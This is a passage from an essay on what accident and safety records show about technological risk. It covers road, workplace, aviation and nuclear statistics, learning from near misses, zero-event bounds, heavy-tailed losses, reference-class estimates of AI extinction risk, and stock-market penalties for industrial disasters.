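But Americans also drive far more than they did, so deaths per person are a better measure of the harm driving does than deaths per mile, which better measure how safe driving is. Road deaths rose from 1,174 in 1909 to 39,254 in 2024, while the population grew from about 90 million to 340 million, so the average American was about nine times as likely to die on the road in 2024 as in 1909. The risk per person has fallen by about 60 percent since 1937, however. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) reports that from 1975 to 2024, deaths fell by 64 percent per mile but only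 44 percent per person.

Progress has also stalled, with American roads no safer per mile in 2025 than in 2014. The rate reached a record low of 1.08 in 2014, then climbed to 1.38 in 2021. The road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

### Workplaces

CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* gives a rate of 61 deaths at work per 100,000 workers in 1913. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) gives a rate of 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, which is 95 percent lower.

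This comparison joins records that different bodies compiled in different ways. According to the National Safety Council's *100 years*, the United States had no comprehensive national count of workplace deaths until 1992. Earlier estimates differ widely. For 1980, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Figure 5. Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013* uses a National Safety Council rate of 13, whereas the CDC's rate is 7.5. The same table shows the rate dropping from 9.0 in 1990 to 4.9 in 1995, but the source changes between those years, which may account for much of the drop. Still, the overall decline is too large for such errors to account for. Even if the true rate in 1913 was only half the official one, the fall would be 89 percent. Like the road figures, the workplace rate has barely changed recently, and it was 3.4 in 2015.

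In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker puts the declines over the twentieth century at 96 percent for car accidents, 99 percent for plane crashes and 95 percent for deaths at work. The records broadly support him, but his figure for car accidents holds only per mile, and Barnett's series begins too late to test his figure for plane crashes.

### How much of the decline is feedback?

The workplace death rate can fall without any job becoming safer if people move out of dangerous jobs. Suppose 40 percent of workers are in mining and farming, where 20 per 100,000 die each year, and the rest are in offices, where 2 per 100,000 die. The overall rate is 9.2 per 100,000. If only 5 percent stay in mining and farming and the others move to offices, it drops to 2.9. HR Reporter's *New technology and tougher safety standards are affecting the fatality rate* lists a similar shift towards service jobs among the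 causes of the American decline after 1980, along with new technology and stricter laws.

But the shift can't explain the whole decline. In 1980–1995 mining was the most dangerous American industry, with 30.3 deaths per 100,000 workers. The average for all workers in 1913 was twice that. Even if everyone in 1913 had been a miner, a large part of the decline would still have to come from safer work.

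Road deaths depend heavily on how people drive. Between 2019 and 2021 the death rate per mile rose by 24 percent. The cars were mostly the same, so the rise must have come mainly from changes in who drove, when and how during the pandemic. Road deaths also depend on medical care. Robert Noland, in *Medical treatment and traffic fatality reductions in industrialized countries* (2003), found that better treatment of injuries accounted for part of the fall in road deaths across rich countries.

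The effect of regulation is hard to see in the long series of road death rates. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set vehicle safety standards. The death rate fell by about 2.9 percent a year from 1925 to 1965 and by about 3.3 percent a year from 1966 to 2014. As with steamboats, travel was getting safer long before the main federal law. State and local governments were licensing drivers and improving roads throughout, so the trend doesn't show that the market was responsible. The federal standards may still have helped, since the easiest improvements had probably been made by 1966 and the old pace may have become harder to keep up.

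Seat belts show how hard it is to separate the effects of engineering, markets and law on safety. Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety equipment had saved about 613,000 American lives since 1960, more than half of them through belts. Engineers had the design in the 1950s, but few buyers paid for it. Federal rules required belts in every new car from 1968, but most drivers didn't wear them until states began to require it in the 1980s. Law did much more than the market to get people to use belts.

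Barnett suggests that flying has become safer through a mixture of technology such as collision-avoidance systems, better training, and the work of regulators and investigators. But his study with Reig Torra measures the decline in deaths without testing its causes. They sort countries into three groups by safety record and find 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the least safe group as in the safest. Since airlines everywhere buy many of the same aircraft, good aircraft design can't be enough on its own. National wealth may explain some of the gap, although China is in the safest group and several richer countries are not.

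Voluntary standards may help too. Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. But the other airlines mostly fly smaller propeller aircraft, which have about four times the accident rate of jets, so only part of the difference is due to the audit.

### Studies of airlines and rockets

Death rates show that an industry improved, but not whether it learned from its failures. To find out, researchers have compared what happened to organizations with different histories of failure.

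In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan used data on American airlines from 1983 to 1997 to test whether an airline's accident rate depended on how varied the causes of its earlier accidents and incidents were. An airline that has had a pilot error, an engine fault and a maintenance mistake cannot simply blame its pilots, so it has to look harder for explanations. Airlines with more varied causes had fewer accidents afterwards, but this was mainly true of specialists, which had a narrow range of operations. Generalist airlines learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology.

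In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied orbital rocket launches around the world since 1957. They estimated how an organization's earlier successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and organizations retained what they learned from failure for longer. One likely reason is that a lost rocket leads to an investigation, whereas a successful launch, even a lucky one, seldom does.

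Near misses ought to be the cheapest lessons. Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), with data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. In simplified form, their model is

ln(*λ*) = *a* + *b*₁(own accidents) + *b*₂(others' accidents) + *b*₃(near misses).

Here *λ* is the number of accidents the model predicts for an airline, and *a* is a separate constant for each airline, so the model compares each airline with itself at other times. A negative *b* means accidents become rarer after that kind of experience. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of danger.

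Such studies have a statistical weakness. An airline whose risk never changes might happen to have one accident in ten years. No accidents follow it, so when researchers compare the airline with itself over time, it appears to have learned perfectly from the accident. Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder warned in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017) that the usual methods can find learning from failure where there is only chance. This casts doubt on estimates of how much organizations learn from their own accidents. The results for other airlines' accidents and for near misses are less affected, because those events are not the outcome the model predicts.

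### When a near miss makes people bolder

Dillon and Tinsley had already found in experiments that people can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. People judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one who failed.

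In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm or stop and wait. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive more often than those who didn't, although both groups were given the same probability of damage. Knowing about the earlier storms made the danger feel smaller but added no new information about the odds.

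A near miss can justify more confidence when the risk is uncertain. If someone thinks a storm is equally likely to have a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of wrecking the rover, one safe passage should lower their estimate from 30 percent to about 24. The participants already knew the probability, so a near miss should not have made them more confident. People in real organizations rarely know it, so they may be right to relax somewhat after a near miss, but a few escapes are weak evidence that a risk is small.

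In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions if they thought of a past storm as one that had missed them. They took more if the description of the storm included signs of how close the damage had come, such as a tree that fell on a neighbour's car. This fits the finding that airlines learned only from near misses that looked dangerous.

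### How lessons fade

Organizations can forget even well-understood lessons. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied American shipyards that built the same type of cargo ship during the Second World War, and found that the yards quickly lost the skill they had gained from production. The study was about productivity, but staff who leave a shipyard or an airline also take their knowledge of past accidents with them.

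Engineers can also forget why an old rule existed. In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that major bridge failures had come about thirty years apart: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and several box-girder bridges around 1970. They argued that engineers who had grown used to a successful type of bridge made it longer or lighter, until an effect that had not mattered in earlier bridges brought one down. The timing may be a coincidence, because five failures picked from a long history are weak evidence of a pattern. But the explanation is plausible even without a regular interval, and it implies that a long run of success can increase the danger.

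### Confidential reports and independent investigators

Aviation has done more than any other industry to preserve the lessons of its failures. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

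The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a national reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA's analysts remove names from the reports, send out alerts about urgent hazards and make the rest available for research. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have sent in more than 2 million reports. Researchers can use them to identify problems but, because reporting is voluntary, not to measure how common those problems are.

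A different body investigates accidents. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress separated from the Department of Transportation in 1975. Its independence matters because the regulator's rules may be part of the cause. The board can only make recommendations, and the FAA decides whether to turn them into rules. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, states that an investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. American law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's reports as evidence.

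So aviation gives up some punishment to get information about mistakes. The economic theory of liability suggests that this should make people less careful, but pilots have a stronger reason for care than any fine, because a pilot who makes a fatal mistake usually dies in the crash. Immunity would be riskier in an industry whose mistakes mainly hurt outsiders.

The system is also far from complete. IATA found that governments had finished only 63 percent of the accident reports that Annex 13 requires for 2019 to 2023. Africa had the lowest share, 19 percent, and the worst accident rate. Russia and its neighbours had the highest share, 81 percent, but the second-worst accident rate, so finishing the reports is not enough to make flying safe. The system also did not prevent the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, less than five months after the first.

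### The conditions for learning

Airlines operate many similar aircraft, so even rare faults appear fairly often. At 38 million flights a year worldwide, a failure that happens once in 10 million flights will occur about four times a year. In an industry that ran its machines only 10,000 times a year, the same failure would occur once every thousand years on average. Cars and factory machines also exist in large numbers. But similarity matters as much as numbers, because a lesson from one aircraft helps another only if the two share the fault. Downer's account of airliners suggests that manufacturers kept their designs similar partly for this reason.

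Small failures are much more common than large ones in aviation, and they give engineers a chance to act early. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, of which 43 killed nobody, and pilots report far more minor mistakes. Studying small failures helps prevent large ones only if they have the same causes. Engineers may learn little about mid-air collisions, for example, from a plane that scraped its tail on the runway.

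Investigators also need to find the cause, so airliners carry recorders that can survive a crash. Once investigators understood that crews were flying working aircraft into the ground without realising it, engineers could build a device to warn pilots, and after the TWA crash the FAA ordered airlines to install it. ICAO recorded only one accident of this type in 2025, but it accounted for more than a tenth of the year's deaths.

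Finally, the industry has to survive the failure. After the crash at Ahmedabad, airlines kept flying, and investigators recovered both flight recorders within days.

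## What a record without catastrophe can show

Airlines have had enough crashes for researchers to measure how quickly flying became safer. Nobody can do this for technological catastrophes, because by the usual count there have been none. This absence is encouraging, as people who argue from the safety record say, but how encouraging depends on how many technologies could have caused a catastrophe.

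### The bound from zero events

Suppose that each of *n* technologies had the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that the outcomes were independent. The chance that none of them caused one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. At 95 percent confidence, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest value that they can't rule out:

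*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so when *n* is large the bound is close to 3/*n*.

For 100 past technologies, the bound is about 3 percent each. But perhaps 95 of them, such as the bicycle, could never have caused a catastrophe. Their clean records then tell us nothing about the other five, for which the bound is about 45 percent. (The shortcut 3/*n* would give 60 percent, so it is too crude for such a small number.)

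Both bounds can be correct. If five technologies each have a 45 percent risk of catastrophe and 95 have none, the average risk is about 2 percent. Someone who picks one of the hundred at random can be fairly confident that it won't cause a catastrophe, unless they know it is one of the five.

The bound is the highest risk compatible with the record, and the true risk may be far lower. A best estimate requires a prior, meaning an opinion about *p* formed before looking at the record. One standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives an estimate of 1/(2 + 2*n*), which is 0.5 percent for 100 technologies and 8 percent for five. If every value of *p* seemed equally likely at the start, the estimates would be 1 percent and 14 percent.

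The same method can be applied to years. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and 81 years without an event put an upper bound of 3.6 percent on the annual risk. A risk that high would mean about a 97 percent chance of nuclear war within the next century, and eight decades without one are too few to rule that risk out.

### Freitas-Groff's survey

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction. He calls the exercise rough and wants people to adjust its results. One class consists of past inventions that an observer might have feared would end humanity. None did, so he used the Jeffreys estimate and a stricter bound at 99 percent confidence. He counted the inventions in three ways, and the table gives his results for the first ten years after an invention. The numbers of inventions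 in the table are inferred from his results.

| What he counted | Inventions | Estimated risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every invention that seemed threatening | about 91 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Distinct categories of such inventions | about 10 | 4.5% | 37% |
| Past inventions likely to have seemed threatening, judging by the share of today's emerging technologies that do | about 7.5 | 5.9% | 46% |

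Every row uses the same history, but the estimates vary by a factor of about eleven. Freitas-Groff thinks even the lower figures are probably too high, because the method leaves out everything else people know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

His other classes differ even more. These are his figures for 50 years:

| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
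|---|---|---|
| Other species wiped out by a newly capable species | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Depending on how he combines the classes, Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He gives most weight to the class of species, where the average again depends on which species he counts. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, so the average is 50 percent if the class contains only humans. It falls to 6 percent if the class contains all eight living species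 of great ape and the other seven caused no extinctions, and to 0.1 percent for all of the roughly 450 primate species.

Freitas-Groff acknowledges the objection that his survey is what Alexander calls reference class tennis. He answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the survey at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. That is a fair defence, but it leaves the choice of class to judgement. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that extinction from AI has no reference class. A car insurer can group drivers by city, age and type of car and check the grouping against next year's claims, but nobody can check a grouping of extinctions this way. If this is right, the objection applies equally to anyone who takes a reassuring base rate from past inventions.

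### Heavy tails

The bound treats a catastrophe as something that either happens or doesn't, but accidents also vary in size. For some hazards the sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that the few largest events account for most of the total harm. The average from a short record is then usually too low. Suppose minor accidents cost an industry $1 million every year, and each year there is also a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs $10 billion. The true average cost is $101 million a year. But there is a 60 percent chance that 50 years will pass without the large accident, and the average over those years would be $1 million.

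A common model of heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is larger than *x* is

(*u*/*x*)^*α*.

Here *u* is the size of the smallest event counted, and a lower *α* means a heavier tail. If *α* is 2, accidents ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, so the large ones add little to the total damage. If *α* is 0.55, they are only three and a half times as rare, so each tenfold step in size adds almost three times as much damage as the step before. When *α* is 1 or less, the average damage per event is infinite unless something limits how large an event can be.

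### The cost of nuclear accidents

Nuclear power seems to follow this pattern. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette collected 174 accidents and incidents between 1946 and 2014, at mines and fuel factories as well as power stations. To compare very different events, they expressed each as a cost in dollars, counting $6 million for every death.

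Some of their findings support the weak claim. Events costing at least $20 million became rarer per reactor from the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl in 1986, and then settled at about one a year worldwide. The median cost of an event also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. The researchers think the industry's response to Three Mile Island probably explains the fall in cost, but they add that the industry may also have begun to report more small events, which would lower the median without making any reactor safer.

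But the tail of the loss distribution grew heavier after 1980. Very large losses had been rare enough for the average to be meaningful, while the later losses fit a Pareto distribution with an *α* of about 0.55, which has no finite mean. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), a summary by the same researchers based on 216 events, attributes 84 percent of all the damage to Chernobyl and Fukushima. An average of the industry's losses calculated in March 1986, a month before Chernobyl, would have included neither accident.

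The 2015 version estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The published version (2017) lengthened that period to 60 to 150 years, or a risk of 0.5 to 1.2 percent a year. The expected cost is even less certain. It is about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima and $5.5 billion if one could cost ten times as much, and the data don't show where the limit lies.

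The main objection, which the researchers discuss themselves, is that past losses may be a poor guide to future ones, because every reactor is different and the industry fixes the faults that each accident reveals. They reply that insurers successfully price risks for companies that also learn from their accidents. This is a good answer for the frequency of ordinary accidents, of which there are dozens, but a weaker one for the most severe accidents, where the estimates depend heavily on two events. The forecasts also leave out any improvements made since Fukushima, and the costs include evacuations, which Pinker regards as an overreaction.

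They also report "dragon kings", accidents too large to fit even the Pareto distribution. The four largest releases of radiation were much larger than the rest, which suggests that beyond some point an accident runs out of control. That explanation is plausible, but the analysis used only 15 releases.

The alternative is to work from the plant's design, listing the ways a reactor could fail and estimating the probability and damage of each. Wheatley and his colleagues argue that these analyses greatly underestimate the risk because they omit scenarios and cascades. Specialists in the method answer that most analyses cover only faults that begin inside the plant. That explains the low estimates but is not very reassuring, since the tsunami at Fukushima came from outside. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, later attributed 95 percent of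 the risk to external factors.

In a separate study of past core melts, Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting estimated one melt for every 3,704 years of reactor operation. With the 388 reactors that Wheatley and his colleagues assume, that means one melt worldwide about every ten years. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. The disagreement is hard to settle with so few melts, because even at Rose and Sweeting's rate, the world would have a one in five chance of going 15 years without another.

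The frequency of accidents and the size of the largest ones can move in opposite directions, which is the important result for the strong claim. Wheatley told the University of Sussex that the responses to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had helped but had not removed the possibility of a disaster like Fukushima.

### Cirillo and Taleb against Pinker

War has a much longer record. People seldom count it as a technological failure because it is deliberate, but its record shows how hard it is to tell whether a heavy-tailed risk has fallen. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker described the "long peace", the absence of war between great powers since 1945. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) tested the idea on 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people.

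The tail was so heavy that the average number of deaths appeared to be infinite, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the limit, a world population of 7.2 billion, moved to infinity. They fitted the tail on the new scale and converted the result back. After adjusting old wars for population growth, they estimated a true average of 37 million deaths for wars above their threshold of 145,000, compared with 18 million in the historical record. Historians' figures for ancient wars are unreliable, but the tail stayed about as heavy when Cirillo and Taleb varied the death tolls or removed some wars at random.

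Cirillo and Taleb also measured the time between large wars. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random, the chance of 60 years without one is about 52 percent, so a gap that long is no evidence of change. When they adjusted for population, the average gap fell to 35 years and the chance to 18 percent, which is still too high to prove that anything has changed. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb calls the drop in war after 1945 an optical illusion, since almost any period looks peaceful if it begins just after the deadliest war on record.

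But the test can't show that war is as likely as ever. Cirillo and Taleb write that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) states that the risk has not been decreasing, which does not follow from those data. *No peace in our time?*, a forum post on the dispute, similarly concludes that the argument fails to disprove the long peace.

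Pinker had already answered an earlier essay by Taleb. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he accepts that war deaths have a heavy tail and denies ever claiming that a major war can't happen. He also offers what he considers better evidence than the number of quiet years: developed countries had cut conscription and military spending, stopped planning wars against one another, and almost given up conquering territory. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns the causes of war, and we don't have to wait another century to collect it. But it can go out of date, as the claim about conquest did when Russia invaded Ukraine.

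Pinker also made a point that weakens his later argument about technology. When Taleb accused him of using the fall in crime to draw conclusions about war, Pinker replied that he had argued the opposite, because murder and war follow very different statistical processes. He added that wars could become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive. The same reasoning applies to accidents and catastrophes, so it counts against premise 3 of the argument from the safety record.

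### What survivors can observe

As Torres noted, nobody would be left to record an extinction, so the historical record can make extinctions look rarer than they are. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the anthropic shadow in 2010, writing mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50 percent chance of being hit by a large asteroid. An impact kills everyone nine times out of ten. Asteroids hit 500 planets, and people survive on 50 of those and on the 500 that were missed. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors have a crater, so survivors who pooled their records would put the chance of an impact at 9 percent instead of 50 percent.

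The anthropic shadow almost disappears for events that leave most observers alive. If the impact killed everyone only one time in ten, 450 of the 950 planets with survivors would have a crater, or 47 percent. So the shadow could hide a risk of extinction, but not a catastrophe that kills ten million people and leaves billions alive.

One objection is that survival is evidence of safety. Suppose 1,000 civilisations adopt a technology that destroys half of them, and another 1,000 adopt a harmless one. All 1,500 survivors have clean records, and two-thirds have the harmless technology. A survivor who doesn't know which kind it has should therefore think the harmless one twice as likely as the destructive one. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he would not be alive to notice if they had killed him.

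Those who reject this reasoning say that observers could only have found themselves alive, whatever the risk was, so their survival tells them nothing about it. The firing squad example makes that hard to accept, but philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. The dispute has limited bearing on the safety record because, even if survival counts fully as evidence, five dangerous technologies without a catastrophe give an upper bound of only 45 percent on the risk per technology.

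### Near misses and mechanisms

Near misses can provide some of the information that a clean record lacks. French nuclear operators report about 12,000 events a year, of which 600 to 800 count as significant for safety. But counting near misses does not by itself lower the upper bound on the yearly risk of catastrophe. Suppose an industry has 700 serious incidents a year for 20 years and no catastrophe. With 14,000 incidents, the upper bound on the chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe is 3/14,000. Multiplying this by 700 incidents a year gives 15 percent a year, the same bound that 3/*n* gives for 20 years without a catastrophe when incidents are not counted.

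Near misses become useful when engineers know how one failure leads to the next. If 1 in 100 incidents disables the cooling, and tests suggest that the containment would fail in 1 in 1,000 of those cases, then 700 incidents a year imply a 0.7 percent annual risk of a large release. That is a much better estimate, provided the two failures have no common cause. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* contains 1,250 events that researchers can study this way. Sornette and Ayoub used such precursors to calculate that new designs could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years worldwide.

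Smaller disasters also provide evidence about large ones if both have the same causes. With an *α* of 0.55, a trillion-dollar accident should be about one forty-fifth as frequent as a billion-dollar one. The calculation fails if large accidents run out of control in a way that small ones don't, or if something physical limits the damage. We know without statistics that a steam boiler won't kill a million people, because such a limit exists.

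A low prior is therefore reasonable when people understand a technology well and know of no way for it to cause a catastrophe. Without such priors, we would have to take the 45 percent bound seriously for every new kitchen appliance. Pinker is also right that money is limited and that it would be rash to plan for every disaster someone can imagine. But failing to find a mechanism is reassuring only in proportion to how hard people have looked. CFCs were used in refrigerators for about forty years before chemists worked out that they could destroy the ozone layer.

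## Measured effects of share prices, insolvency and lawsuits on safety

Economists can measure how much pressure markets and courts put on firms to avoid smaller failures, but they can't measure the pressure to avoid catastrophes from a record that contains none. Event studies estimate how much shareholders lose when a firm has an accident. Natural experiments test whether firms became safer after a change in law or ownership that affected them but not other firms. Event studies are more common, but they measure only the size of the penalty, not whether managers respond to it.

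An event study has to separate the accident from everything else that moves a share price. A common model of a share's return on one day is

*R* = *α* + *βR*ₘ + *ε*,

where *R*ₘ is the return on the whole market, *α* is the share's own average return, *β* is how strongly it moves with the market, and *ε* is the rest. Economists estimate *α* and *β* from the months before the accident. Suppose *α* is 0 and *β* is 1. If the market rises by 1 percent on the day of an explosion and the share falls by 2 percent, the accident has cost shareholders 3 percent. If investors judge well, this figure covers every future cost that insurance won't pay, including lost customers, fines and lawsuits.

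### Air crashes and recalls

Insurance pays most of the direct costs of an air crash, but an airline can't insure itself against passengers who choose another carrier. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, looked for this loss after American crashes between 1960 and 1985. They found little or no effect on demand before airline deregulation in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the loss at about 15 percent of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average jet airline. Shareholders lost $4.5 million on average. Even at only $1 million per life, 100 deaths would cost society more than twenty times what shareholders lost.

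Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated crashes blamed on the airline from other crashes, because an average across both could hide a larger penalty for airlines at fault. They found that share prices fell only when the airline was at fault. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that an aircraft manufacturer lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that cast doubt on the aircraft's structure, and that regulation and lawsuits did not account for all of the loss.

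Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, also found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but they attributed these to short-term trading and doubted that the movements gave airlines a direct reason to be safer. Passengers don't apply much pressure either, since they can hardly compare airlines' maintenance, and Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. Flying still became much safer over these decades, so much of the pressure for safety probably came from elsewhere, including regulators and pilots' wish to survive.

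The evidence on recalls is also mixed. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported that shareholders lost far more from drug and car recalls than the recalls cost to carry out, which suggests that investors expected lasting damage to the firm's reputation. Three years later, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls but not the drug recalls. After correcting errors in the data, they found little evidence that shareholders had lost anything. Investors may treat most car recalls as routine.

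### Chemical explosions

Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies responsible lost an average of 1.3 percent of their market value, or $306 million, over two days. Share prices vary so much from day to day that only ten of the 64 losses were statistically significant on their own, but the average loss clearly was.

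Worse accidents cost shareholders more. Each additional death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of $164 million, and a release of toxic chemicals with a further $1 billion, although the true figure for a release could be between $190 million and $1.82 billion. Companies that had had earlier accidents also lost more. An effective market penalty should work this way, because a second explosion is stronger evidence of bad management than a first.

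Investors probably use the number of casualties to judge how badly the plant is damaged and how strict regulators will be. The $164 million is too large to be the price they put on an injured worker, since it is far more than a court would normally award and, even after adjusting for inflation, roughly two thousand times the loss per casualty that Borenstein and Zimmerman found for air crashes.

The economists also began with about 200 explosions and dropped two-thirds from the sample because no listed company was involved. Some of those were at state-owned plants and others at illegal factories, whose owners did not face a fall in share price.

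The next table compares some well-known accidents, using estimates that Capelle-Blancard and Laguna made or collected and Perrow's figures for the deaths at Bhopal. The percentages cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Accident | Company | Immediate deaths | Loss of share value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | General Public Utilities | 0 | 45.5% in two months |
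| Bhopal, 1984 | Union Carbide | 4,000–10,000 | 27% in one month |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Exxon | 0 | 20% in 120 days |
| Toulouse, 2001 | Total | 30 | about 3% in the first days |
| Texas City, 2005 | BP | 15 | about 3% in the first days |

Of these accidents, Bhopal did the most harm but brought the smallest market penalty relative to that harm. Union Carbide's market value fell from about $3.5 billion to $2.5 billion, a loss of between $100,000 and $250,000 for each person killed. That is a tiny fraction of the loss per casualty in ordinary explosions. The owner of Three Mile Island lost a larger share of its value, although the reactor accident killed nobody. Investors were counting what the accident would cost the owner, which had lost a reactor and faced years of expense.

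Accidents can also hurt competitors' shares. In the thirty trading days after Three Mile Island, other utilities with nuclear plants lost about 6 to 7 percent of their value, compared with 1 percent for those without. *Stock Market Reactions to Industrial Disasters*, Fan's student thesis on 58 American explosions, also found that competitors lost value on average, though they gained when the accident was minor. These losses give firms a reason to care about safety across their industry, as the shared charge for nuclear accidents does.

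Event studies can't show whether a company became safer after its share price fell. BP's record is discouraging. Five years after the Texas City explosion, its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. In VoxEU's *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?*, Capelle-Blancard and Laguna expected the court settlement to set a more important precedent than the fall in BP's shares. Managers can easily forget a fall of 3 percent, though one company's history doesn't prove that share prices have no effect on safety.

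### Profit and safety

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profit margins tended to have more accidents afterwards. The correlation was strongest among smaller carriers. An airline short of money may postpone maintenance or hire less experienced pilots, and it has less to lose in a crash. But poor management could cause both low profits and accidents, so the correlation may overstate how much money alone would help.

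Nuclear power offers a better test, because about half of America's reactors changed owners. For decades, regulators had set utilities' electricity prices. From the late 1990s, as states restructured their electricity markets, many utilities sold their reactors to independent companies that had to compete for revenue. Critics feared that the buyers would save money by neglecting safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at reactors they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally in both groups, such as a new national rule. For example, if yearly incidents fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, the method would attribute two of the four avoided incidents to the sale.

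Hausman found that safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity after the sales. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, a summary for general readers, she says more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. The likely reason is that faults that stop a reactor are expensive for an independent owner, who loses all the revenue it would have earned that day.

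The utilities chose which reactors to sell, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected safety later. Hausman also had to use indirect measures, because no American reactor in either group melted down. The study is good evidence that profit can reduce the faults that interrupt production, but much weaker evidence about precautions whose only benefit would be to the public after a meltdown. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, point out that Three Mile Island's owner may have lost more than the public did, whereas Chernobyl caused vast damage outside the plant.

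### Bonds for Texas oil producers

The best test of the judgment-proof problem comes from Texas, where thousands of small firms with few assets produced oil and gas. A well can pollute groundwater long after it stops producing, so the operator is supposed to plug it. An operator with little money could instead leave the state with an unplugged "orphan" well and go bankrupt if anyone sued.

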